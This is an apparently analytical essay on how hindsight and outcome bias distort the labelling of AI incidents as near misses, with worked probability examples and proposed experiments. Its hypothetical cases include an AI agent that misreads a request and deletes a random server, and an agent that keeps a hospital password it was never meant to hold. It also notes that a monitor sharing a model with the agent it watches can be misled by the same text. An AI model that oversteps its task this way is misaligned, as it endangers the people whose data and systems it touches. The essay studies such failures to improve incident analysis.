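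Two meta-analyses estimate the size of hindsight bias by averaging results across many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect size ($d$) of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42.

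The two results are closer than they look. A standard formula converts a correlation $r$ into $d$ when the groups are of equal size:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.17}{\sqrt{1-0.17^2}} \approx 0.35$$

Both analyses found an average effect of somewhat more than a third of a standard deviation. The true average may be lower, because 83 of the 95 studies in the later analysis were published, and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

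The average for incident files is probably lower too. Both analyses found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are much closer to what a coder reads. They also found that attempts to reduce the bias had not made it smaller on average.

A small shift in coders' probability estimates can change many labels if the cases are borderline. Suppose coders mark a danger as recognizable when they think its probability passed a threshold, and their estimates follow a bell curve. If half the estimates would pass the threshold when coders don't know the outcome, an upward shift of 0.39 standard deviations raises that share to about 65%. The same shift would raise a share of 2% to about 5%.

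Christensen-Szalanski and Willham similarly estimated that, for decisions in general, hindsight bias might lead no one to decide differently, or at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Coders who know the outcome should therefore still label obvious cases fairly reliably, and the unreliable labels will be those for borderline cases, where coders already disagree.

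### Judging a decision by its result

An experimenter can isolate outcome bias only if the outcome doesn't change people's view of the odds, so Baron and Hershey told participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead.

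The students gave the same decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, and seven said no, though those seven had still shown the bias.

In Baron and Hershey's third experiment, a man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although no hidden knowledge could have helped him. This makes it much less plausible that the outcome affected students' ratings of the physician because they suspected the physician of knowing something that the description left out.

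Even the result of a gamble he turned down affected how the students judged his decision. They rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost the gamble, and at 9.3 if they learned that he would have won. This is relevant to near misses because it shows that an event that never happened can also affect how people judge a decision, as long as they know how it would have gone.

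*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with a much larger sample of 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated decisions that ended in success 1.78 on average and those that ended in failure 0.68. The effect was $d$ = 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are about two to three times the average for hindsight bias in Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, but the comparison is rough because they come from a single scenario with a stark ending.

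Most participants in this replication thought they should take the outcome into account. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 answered 1 or 2. Those 44 also showed the bias, with a $d$ of 0.64. So a project that wants its coders to set outcomes aside can't assume they agree with that aim, and agreement alone won't be enough to prevent the bias.

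Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the experiments show that ratings differ between success and failure, but not whether failure lowers them, success raises them, or both. This would be useful to know for a database that consists mostly of failures.

### Reviewers who do similar work

Students judging roulette bets are a long way from analysts coding incidents. A closer comparison comes from anaesthesia, where researchers in the American Society of Anesthesiologists' closed-claims project have analysed malpractice claims since 1985. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the project depended on independent reviewers to identify causes and substandard care, so the researchers checked those reviewers for bias. (APSF is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.)

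In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which patients had suffered either a temporary or a permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became a plausible permanent one, or the reverse, and asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care. The anaesthesiologists tended to rate the same care as less appropriate when the injury was permanent.

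Like the anaesthesiologists, incident coders read a short account of something that went wrong, usually after the outcome is known, and classify it by a standard. Many coders, though, don't know their field as well as the anaesthesiologists did. Every patient was hurt in both versions, so the study didn't test cases that ended without injury. Its result concerns the severity of harm more than the difference between harm and a near miss.

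In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied a judgement closer to recognizability. One group of participants acted as officials at a hearing and decided whether a city should employ attendants over the winter as a precaution against a flood. Other participants reviewed parallel evidence at a trial after the flood and decided whether the city should have employed them.

Temple University's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes a study by Kamin and Rachlinski in which participants judged whether a city should hire staff to guard against flooding. At a hearing set before any flood, 24% said that it should, compared with 56.9% who said at a trial set after a flood that it should have done so. The trial figure combines two groups, one of which also heard instructions meant to counter hindsight bias. Participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates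 of its probability.

On the bell-curve reasoning above, moving from 24% to 57% takes a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the average for hindsight bias. One likely reason is that a verdict on the city involves both of Baron and Hershey's routes. The jurors could think the flood more probable than the officials did, and could also blame the city for the damage however probable they thought the flood was. The setting also changed, since officials at a hearing consider the cost of future precautions, while jurors at a trial consider a property owner's claim for compensation. The gap is therefore a poor measure of hindsight bias alone. It may be a better guide to what happens when coders have to say whether a developer "should have known", because they too would be judging both probability and blame.

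Evidence on whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less of it among people familiar with the task. According to Roese and Vohs, a later analysis by Guilbault and colleagues used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation to hindsight bias. Outcome bias also seems to persist among professionals. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports that experienced pilots judged past decisions by their results instead of by the information available at the time.

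None of these studies tested people coding AI incidents, so applying the results to them is an inference. I expect the bias to run in the same direction, because it has appeared with historical events, medical cases and court evidence, and nothing about an AI failure should make its outcome easier to ignore. The size of the effect is much harder to guess. Incident coders follow written rules, often have dated documents and rarely have to compensate a victim, all of which could weaken it. But they may also read dozens of files in which something went wrong and hardly any in which the same technology worked, which could make failure look more predictable than it was.

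The inference is even weaker for language models that code incidents, because researchers attribute the bias in these experiments to human memory and people's need to make sense of events. A model may show a similar pattern for other reasons, or may not show it.

### When it is right to learn from the outcome

Some of this change in judgement may be justified, because an outcome is evidence, and a person who learns that something happened should think it more likely than before. Henriksen and Kaplan accept part of this argument in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*. They warn that knowing the outcome can spoil investigations of medical error, but they also describe hindsight bias as part of a broader process of rapidly updating what one knows.

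Some experiments support the link between hindsight bias and learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023), people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true values. Their memories of their earlier estimates moved towards the truth, even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the bias occurred alongside useful learning.

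A calculation shows where learning ends and error begins. Suppose that a self-driving car runs a red light because of a software fault, and that such faults come in two kinds. With the mild kind, each red light that the car runs has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, say a collision with a full bus. With the severe kind the chance is 20%. An analyst thinks there is a 90% probability that this fault is mild and a 10% probability that it is severe. The best estimate before anyone knows the result is

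$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

Now suppose that the car hits the bus. A severe fault is much more likely to produce that result, so the analyst should now think it much more probable that the fault is severe:

$$P(\text{severe} \mid \text{catastrophe}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.20}{0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.69$$

The estimate for the next red light is then $0.69 \times 20\% + 0.31 \times 1\%$, or about 14%. If the car misses the bus instead, the probability of a severe fault falls from 10% to about 8%, and the estimate for the next red light falls to about 2.6%.

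A catastrophe raises the analyst's estimate far more than a miss lowers it, because the analyst expected a miss. The two changes cancel out when weighted by how often each outcome should occur. A 2.9% chance of ending at 14% and a 97.1% chance of ending at 2.6% average out to 2.9%, the analyst's original estimate.

One collision therefore justifies raising the estimate almost fivefold, from 2.9% to 14%, which is a bigger change than Fischhoff usually saw. But the 14% applies to the next red light. A careful analyst could have estimated only 2.9% before the first one, whether the car then hit the bus or missed it. Hindsight bias is giving something closer to 14% as that earlier estimate.

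Students in Fischhoff's experiments roughly doubled their estimate of an outcome's odds after learning that it had happened. An analyst who did the same here would estimate about 5.5%, which is both much too low to forecast the next red light and nearly twice what anyone could have estimated beforehand.

Roese and Vohs make the same distinction with a medical example. A later X-ray shows a tumour, and a physician testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier X-ray that looks normal. The patient's current doctor should use the later X-ray, but it isn't evidence that the tumour was visible on the earlier one. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), the error is people's failure to realise how much an event has changed their view of the world, not the change itself.

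The objection has some force against Fischhoff's first experiment, which asked how likely each outcome was in the light of the passage. A student who took the ending as a lesson about colonial wars could reasonably have raised the estimate, as Fischhoff acknowledges. If someone had seen four such wars and the Gurkas had won two, a further Gurka victory should raise their estimate of the Gurkas' chances above 50%. But the objection does not explain the second and third experiments, which asked for the answers people would have given without knowing the ending. The right answer there was whatever people who had not read the ending would say, and a lesson about colonial wars could not change that.

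Incident coding raises a harder version of the objection, because the coder seldom knows everything the developer knew. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew from what the later judge also knows. If the judge lacks some of the decision-maker's information, they argue, the outcome is a legitimate clue to it. Without other evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that a terrible outcome followed from a bad decision.

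With the same numbers, the outcome can be strong evidence of what was recognizable inside the company. Suppose the company's engineers had run a diagnostic test that showed which kind of fault the car had, but the coder can't get the results. Before learning the outcome, the coder should think there is a 10% chance that the engineers had seen a severe fault. That estimate should rise to 69% after a collision and fall to 8% after a miss.

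Courts face this problem too, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes them for never working out systematically when an outcome is evidence about earlier risk or about the quality of a decision. Coders can at least notice how much the inference depends on the details. It works in the bus example because the diagnostic test exists and the collision came from the fault that the test would have shown. Once the coder has the test results, the collision is no further evidence of what the engineers had seen. The Arizona death is much weaker evidence of what Uber's engineers knew in December 2016, because the car that ran the red light in San Francisco had a different fault.

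## Which way the bias runs when no catastrophe followed

Unlike the anaesthesiologists and mock jurors in those studies, who knew that something bad had happened, a coder looking at a possible near miss knows that the catastrophe didn't happen. Hindsight bias makes the actual outcome look more likely than it was, so it should make the catastrophe look less likely than it was and lead coders to use the near-miss label too rarely. But coders also know about later events, and a later disaster can make an old failure look worse than it was. Telling coders to "allow for hindsight" therefore doesn't help much unless they know which error they are making.

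### Knowing that nothing happened

Fischhoff's students divided 100% among four possible endings, so when reading about a British victory raised the probability they gave it, the total for the other three had to fall. In a near miss, the catastrophe is one of the endings that didn't happen, so knowing the outcome lowers the probability a coder gives it.

The self-driving car that ran a red light had a 2.9% chance of hitting a full bus. In Fischhoff's experiments, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If knowing that the car missed the bus had the same effect on a coder, the coder would put the earlier chance of a collision at about 1.5%. This error is less than one and a half percentage points, but it halves the estimated risk. Fischhoff tested no ending that people already thought 97% likely, so the size of this error is less certain than its direction.

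### Near misses that pass for successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) provide more direct evidence in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and significantly better than after a failure.

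This is outcome bias more than hindsight bias, since participants judged the manager rather than how likely the outcome was. If people rate a lucky manager the same as a competent one, coders may not code a lucky escape as a near miss.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, everyone read the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option because the danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A coder who has to write down a probability may therefore resist the effect better than one who picks a label by impression, although neither study tested this.

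Some of the reassurance that people take from near misses is reasonable. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting near misses*, explains why safety professionals and everyone else read the same event differently. Suppose that engineers know from long experience that 1 in 100 near misses with a chemical tank ends in an explosion. If near misses rise from 10 a year to 20, the engineers should expect twice as many explosions. Workers who don't know that ratio may notice only that the tank has nearly exploded 100 times and never has. They can reasonably conclude that the chance per near miss is probably below 3%, because a 3% chance would produce 100 escapes in a row only about 5% of the time:

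$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

AI analysts are mostly in the workers' position, because nobody has a reliable ratio of near misses to catastrophes. A long run of harmless failures should reassure them a little, but it doesn't justify feeling safer without changing their estimate of the odds, as Dillon and Tinsley think their participants did.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. By contrast, Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when many people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The wasted evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about the next hurricane, Fran, although the researchers had expected that they might ignore the warnings.

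People can also recognize how bad an event could have been and still not record it. For *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) asked operators at a Dutch chemical plant with a well-used reporting system to keep a private diary of mistakes they had made and corrected. Over 15 working days, 21 operators described 33 such mistakes and said they would normally have reported only three. On average, they rated the potential consequences to be as serious as those of the incidents the plant usually recorded. They gave reasons such as "Mistake had no consequences", or that they had fixed the problem themselves, and none mentioned fear or shame.

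AI databases probably lose many near misses in the same way, before any coder sees them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* adds that acute, dramatic and novel harms are the most likely to be included. A coder could apply every rule correctly and still count too few near misses, because an engineer who fixed a fault at the last minute had no reason to make it public.

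A hospital survey, *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, comes closer to testing the label itself. Only 33% of the 349 nurses recognized a near miss correctly. Another 42% called it a hazard, which understates how close the harm came. The remaining 25% overstated the event by calling it an "adverse event" or a "sentinel event", both categories for more serious events. Understatement was more common, as the near-miss experiments would predict, but the nurses may not have known the definitions.

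### What the summary emphasizes

Whether people learn the right lesson from a near miss depends partly on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect. The pattern held across people with different amounts of real experience with the hazards.

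Researchers call these resilient and vulnerable near misses. The terms describe how people interpret an event, so the same event can fit either one. People can see a hurricane that weakens just before landfall as evidence that a town copes well with storms or that it was lucky.

The "almost happened" framing seems to return people only to their usual level of caution. According to Sandman, people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found a similar pattern with hurricanes. People who read about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss or about one with obvious damage. Reading about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not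 change their appetite for risk.

The framing experiments don't support the opposite worry, that dramatic wording will make coders see near misses everywhere. But the experiments measured precautions, and their results may not apply to coding, because a family that evacuates has to pay for a hotel and writing "near miss" is free.

The editor's wording usually sets the frame for a coder. "The car cleared the junction and nobody was hurt" and "the car missed a pedestrian by half a second" can both be accurate summaries of the same event. Recording what prevented the harm would make the label less dependent on wording. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of AI agent failures with a field for the outcome of any guardrail (a control that should block unsafe actions). The event is some evidence of resilience if the guardrail held, but evidence of luck if it failed and the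 agent happened to reach an empty server.

Even precise measurements leave some room for interpretation. In one month at Atlanta's airport, monitoring equipment recorded 21 occasions on which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground, out of 253,360 interactions. Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley asked whether such figures mean that a collision is more likely or that the airport is good at handling aircraft close together.

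### Watching a crash that hasn't happened yet

Video can make an accident look nearly certain even to people who don't know how it ended. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) compared computer animations of traffic accidents with written descriptions and diagrams. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, the participants were 117 undergraduates and the animations came from real court cases. One 19-second animation showed a car trying to overtake an 18-wheeler and hitting an oncoming truck, and an 11-second one showed a truck avoiding a slow vehicle and hitting a bus.

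Some participants saw the whole accident and then had to answer as if they hadn't. Others saw a version that stopped before the collision. Everyone estimated how likely each outcome was, from no accident to the serious one that took place. As usual, people who knew about the crash generally thought it had been more likely than the others did, and the animations more than doubled this hindsight bias.

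But *Animated crash* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that people who watched the animation up to the moment just before the crash thought a crash more likely than any other group did, including the people who had seen it happen. The researchers named this the propensity effect. It appeared only with moving images, and only when the clip stopped close to the collision. According to *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010), the effect was absent when participants paged through still pictures of the same scenes at their own pace. Roese and Vohs attribute the effect to people mistaking the sense of watching something move towards a collision for knowledge of where it will end up.

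A later experiment may show something similar. In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, Calvillo and Gomes (2010) showed people eight animations. One group stopped each animation when they felt certain that an accident would occur. The other group watched each accident first, then stopped the replay when they thought a first-time viewer would be certain. The second group stopped later. Calvillo and Gomes call this hindsight bias, but hindsight bias should make an accident seem obvious sooner. People who knew the ending seem to have underestimated how quickly a first-time viewer would feel certain.

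A coder who pauses dashcam footage of a near miss as the car bears down on a pedestrian could feel sure that it will hit, and so overestimate how close the harm came. However, both animations in the study by Roese and colleagues ended in a crash, so the results don't show what people think after watching a car miss. The harmless ending might reassure them, or the sense of an approaching collision might stay with them. The experiment does show that hiding the ending from coders won't guarantee a fair estimate, because a clip that stops half a second too early may mislead them more than the ending would.

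### Pressures toward too many labels

Foam debris struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before Columbia's last flight, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). None of those strikes caused a disaster, and NASA treated the flights as successes. After a foam strike caused Columbia to break apart on re-entry in 2003, the earlier launches came to be seen as near misses, although nothing about them had changed.

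Relabeling the earlier foam strikes as near misses was at least partly right, because Columbia showed what such debris could do. The danger was also visible beforehand, and the accident investigators blamed NASA's safety climate for its failure to see the strikes as near misses. Still, the case shows how later harm of the same kind can reverse a label, and this could also happen when the events are less alike. Uber's 2016 red-light failure and its 2018 fatal crash involved different faults, yet the death made the earlier event look like a warning.

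A study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley provides some direct evidence that accident history affects which close calls people notice. According to a summary by Georgetown's McDonough School of Business, airlines learned from near misses in a recognized category if people knew that category had caused accidents before, but they tended to learn little from other near misses. The study didn't check whether any label was wrong, so it is an inference that later accidents also lead coders to label too many old events as near misses.

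Later theories of AI risk could have a similar effect, but the evidence for this is entirely indirect. Incident files often contain little about causes, so a coder has to fill the gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, for which the recorded cause was just "distributional bias". A coder who has since read about AI systems that deceive their developers may read such a thin file as the beginning of something much worse. Language models could add to the problem. Sidhu and colleagues describe work in which models infer candidate causes from incident reports, and the training data of a 2026 model includes theories that nobody had written down in 2016.

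A new theory can also be correct, and coders should then use it to judge closeness and size, as they would any later fact. They go wrong when they settle on it without considering more ordinary explanations. Roese and Vohs (2012) describe focusing on a single causal explanation as a consequence of hindsight bias, and report that thinking about alternative causes can reduce the bias.

There is direct experimental evidence that vivid retelling increases hindsight bias about accidents that happened, because the animations more than doubled it. The effect for near misses is an inference, but it is a particular concern because the evidence constrains their reconstructions less. Roese and Vohs warn that an animation can hide the guesswork behind a reconstruction and make other possibilities seem less likely. A reconstruction of a crash must at least end with the wreck that investigators found.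 If a documentary shows how a near miss could have killed fifty people, its makers have to invent the deaths, and no evidence at the scene can disprove their version.

The remaining source of bias is the way people search old records. Sandman argues that after a serious accident, people look for earlier warnings and almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the similar warnings that no accident followed. When a tank explodes, an investigator should ask whether it had more near misses than tanks that did not explode.

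A small calculation shows why the search nearly always succeeds. Suppose that investigators would accept any of ten kinds of event as a warning, and that each appears independently in the records of 20% of all tanks. The chance that a tank has at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Investigators would find a warning for 89% of exploded tanks even if none of the ten possible warnings had anything to do with explosions. Tinsley writes that "many, if not most" man-made disasters follow near misses. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how well a near miss predicts disaster unless we also know what share of systems that never failed had near misses.

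AI companies and researchers face this problem whenever a new event, such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, leads them to re-examine old files. Better search tools could make it worse. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for linking each new report to existing incidents with a similar meaning. This should help editors group related reports, as intended. But a coder who used it to look for warnings would get the old failures that most resemble the new one, without comparable failures that were not followed by anything worse. The conclusion that this would produce too many near-miss labels is again an inference, because Sandman gives an argument without measurements.

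### Immediate outcome and later history

The table combines what happened at the time with what happened afterwards. The top row's examples are real and the bottom row's are invented. If serious harm occurred, the event is not a near miss for that harm, so the expected error is in judging how likely and how recognizable the danger was.

| Immediate outcome | No similar harm later | Similar harm later |
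|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | Too few near-miss labels. An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications and the State Department processes none. | Too many near-miss labels. An Uber car runs a red light in 2016, and another Uber car kills a pedestrian in 2018. |
| Serious harm | The danger seems too likely and too recognizable. A self-driving car hits a bus, and nothing similar happens again. | The same error, probably larger. A self-driving car hits a bus, and other cars in the fleet do so within a year. |

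The top-left cell has the best support, from Dillon and Tinsley's ratings of managers and the diaries from the chemical plant. The visa case belongs there for now, but it would move to the right if another agent's unwanted applications did serious damage next year. Coders who had dismissed it as a glitch might then call it a warning.

The top-right cell is the least certain because the harmless ending and the later harm bias coders in opposite directions. If the two effects were equally strong, they would cancel out and coders would be right by accident. The predicted error is too many labels, because the later harm is often why someone reopens the file, and a coder looking for a warning is likely to find one. No study here compares the strength of the two effects.

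The bottom row is based on general research on hindsight bias, where the results are also mixed. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that after people learned the outcomes, they rated them 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable, but their memories of what they had expected still moved 7.2 points toward what happened. The bottom-left cell may also have some bias in the other direction, because a crash that never recurs is easy to dismiss as a freak accident.

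A fairly cheap experiment could test the top row. Researchers would give three groups of coders the same account of an AI failure and ask how likely a catastrophe had been at that moment. The first group would learn nothing about the ending, the second would learn that nobody was hurt, and the third would also learn that a similar system later killed someone. The top-left prediction is that the second group will give lower estimates than the first, and the top-right prediction is that the third group will give higher estimates than the first. Either prediction would be wrong if the estimates were equal or differed in the opposite direction.

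Each group would need about 100 coders to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, the average for hindsight bias in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues. Detecting an effect of 0.12, as in the Brazilian replication, would take about 1,100 per group. The researchers should ask coders for a near-miss label as well as a probability, since Dillon and Tinsley's participants could feel safer without changing their estimate of the odds.

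Existing databases could provide a rougher check. Researchers could take failures that coders had classified before a major accident and have new coders reclassify them afterwards by the same rules. If later harm inflates the labels, the share of failures labelled near misses should rise more among those that resemble the accident than among unrelated ones. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that coders had become more alarmed about AI in general.

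## How close the harm was and how large it could have been

Experiments like these could show that later knowledge shifts coders' estimates, but not which estimate is right. To judge that, coders have to agree on what "close" means, and there are two main accounts. Harm was close on the counterfactual account if a small change to events would have produced it, and on the probabilistic account if it was likely to follow from the failure. Harm is often close on both accounts. For example, when a pedestrian jumps clear of a car that has run a red light, a collision was fairly likely, and half a second's delay would have caused one.

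### Where the two accounts disagree

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to delete an unused server, and the agent misreads the request and deletes one of 1,000 servers at random. It picks server 417, which is empty. Server 418 holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records. On the counterfactual account, the hospital came very close to losing its records, since changing one digit would have destroyed them. On the probabilistic account, the chance of losing them was 1 in 1,000, and it would have been the same if they had been on server 902.

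The disagreement can also go the other way, when a harm was likely but only a large change to events would have produced it. Suppose a fault makes an AI trading program place ruinous orders, but it appears on Christmas Day, when the stock exchange is closed, and an engineer fixes it that evening. For the loss to happen, the fault would have had to appear on another day or the exchange would have had to open at Christmas, and either is a much bigger change than altering a single digit. But if the fault was equally likely to appear on any day of the year, and the exchange opens on about 250 of them, the chance of a loss was about 68%.

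A forecaster needs the probabilistic account. In 100 failures like the agent's, the chance of losing the hospital's records at least once is under 10%, while 100 faults like the trading program's would cause about 68 losses.

A problem with the probabilistic account is that the chance of harm depends on how the coder describes the failure. The chance of a loss was 68% given a fault on some day of the year, but zero given a fault on Christmas Day. If the description included every detail of the day, no uncertainty would remain, and every harmless event would be coded as having had no chance of causing harm.

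The coder has to decide which details of the incident to vary when imagining how it could have gone. A workable rule is to keep the fault fixed and vary whatever had no causal connection to it, such as the date or who was on the pavement. To apply the rule, the coder needs to know something about the fault. If a self-driving car misreads traffic lights only when the sun is low, for example, the coder can't treat all hours as equally likely. The sun is low just after dawn and just before dusk, when many people are travelling to and from work in winter.

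The counterfactual account remains useful because it requires less information. A reporter at the scene can find out that a pedestrian jumped out of the way, which is enough to identify a small change that could have led to a collision, but nobody there knows how often such failures end in one. A coder who relies on this account should still expect some labels to reflect coincidence more than danger.

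### Why some failures feel close

*Propensities and Counterfactuals* (Kahneman and Varey, 1990) examines what people mean when they say something almost happened. It distinguishes two ways of judging how likely an outcome was. A disposition rests on what was known before the episode began, such as two football teams' past results. A propensity rests on cues from the episode itself, such as the weaker team drawing level and attacking in the last minute. People say the weaker team "almost won" if its propensity to win became strong, even if its chances were poor at kick-off.

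Speed and a shrinking gap make harm feel close, which helps explain why a car bearing down on a pedestrian seems like the model of a near miss. Software failures often lack these cues. An AI agent might obtain the password to a hospital's records, keep it for a week and never use it. Nothing visibly approaches a disaster, so there is no moment when the agent "almost" did harm, yet the risk over that week could have been higher than the risk from the car. Coders who rely on how close the harm feels will probably find too many near misses among vehicles and robots and too few among agents.

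Propensity also changes as an event unfolds. The chance that the car will hit somebody may be 3% when it starts to run the light and 90% just before the pedestrian jumps out of the way. Both figures can be correct, so a coding rule has to specify which moment to use. Using the highest probability reached would make almost any late rescue look like a near-certain disaster. The moment of failure is better for forecasting because the next failure will also start from that point.

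### Counting the barriers that remained

Engineers estimate how close a failure came to causing an accident by asking which barriers remained and how likely each was to fail. The US nuclear regulator does this with detailed models of each power station. The method also works on a small scale.

Suppose that a self-driving car starts to run a red light while a group of schoolchildren is crossing. A separate braking system should detect the children, and it fails on 1 in 10 such occasions. If it fails, a safety driver should brake, and the company's drivers miss 1 hazard in 100. Let $F$ be the failure at the light, $B_1$ the failure of the braking system, $B_2$ the failure of the driver and $C$ the catastrophe. The conditional probability of catastrophe is

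$$P(C \mid F) = P(B_1 \mid F) \times P(B_2 \mid F, B_1)$$

If the two barriers fail independently of each other, this is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the car misread the light because of low sun. The same glare can blind both the braking system's camera and the driver, who is looking in the same direction. If the driver misses the children half the time when glare has blinded the camera, the probability of catastrophe becomes $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, or 1 in 20. The shared cause makes the catastrophe 50 times as likely, even though each barrier seems as reliable as before when considered alone.

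The drivers' record of missing 1 hazard in 100 may be accurate, but it can't apply to driving into the sun. If both barriers fail on 5% of these occasions, the driver must fail on at least 5% of them. The 1% is an average over all the company's driving, most of it in good light. Reliability figures for any safeguard are likely to have this problem, because people rarely measure safeguards under the unusual conditions where they need them most.

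A coder working from a news report could seldom justify either 0.001 or 0.05. The report might mention that the driver braked in time, and perhaps that the sun was low, but it would rarely give failure rates. Even two good failure rates would not show whether the barriers were independent. A coder who multiplies them assumes independence without evidence, and in this example that assumption produces the lowest figure.

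Averaging the two figures shows how much depends on the coder's suspicions. If the coder thinks there is an 80% chance that the barriers were independent and a 20% chance that glare affected both, the estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.0108$$

About 93% of that total comes from the possibility the coder considers less likely. Changing the 20% to 10% would almost halve the total, and the coder would have no basis in the article for choosing between the two figures.

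It would be more honest to record the range from 0.001 to 0.05, list the barriers the report mentions and note any sign of a common cause. For AI agents, one such sign is a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it watches, since text that misleads one could well mislead the other.

### When a safeguard worked

In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The break-up set off most of the arming steps in one of them, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. He thought it credible that a mid-air break-up could have short-circuited the switch too. The break-up would then have been a shared cause, like the glare. Bill Stevens, another Sandia safety engineer, later observed that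 some people could say the bomb had worked as designed, and others that only one switch had prevented the explosion.

Both descriptions are accurate, and coding rules differ on which should decide the label. Atherton and McGregor normally leave out events in which a built-in safeguard did its job. Van der Schaaf and Kanse define near misses as situations in which accidents could have happened without a "timely and effective recovery". Their definition requires a successful recovery, whether it came from inside or outside the system.

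There are good reasons to call an event a success when a safeguard worked as planned. A bungee jumper stops a few metres above the ground, but nobody would say that she nearly died, because the cord is reliable and everyone planned on using it. Counting every activation of a safeguard as a near miss would also penalize caution. If a company makes its cars brake earlier and more often, it will record more near misses even though its cars have become safer.

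The counterargument is that the safeguard could fail on any activation. Suppose a company's emergency brakes fail once in 1,000 activations. With 10 activations a year, the company should expect one accident a century. If a software update makes its cars misread more traffic lights and activations rise to 1,000 a year, the company should expect one accident a year. Every activation before the first crash would look like a success, so a database that left out successes would show no change until then.

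The diary study at the Dutch chemical plant supports counting recoveries. The operators' mistakes were potentially as serious as recorded incidents, but their only lasting effects were a few minor delays, losses or repair costs, so the outcomes gave almost no indication of how serious the mistakes could have been. Van der Schaaf and Kanse hoped the plant would avoid an attitude of "all's well that ends well" and study what made recovery possible.

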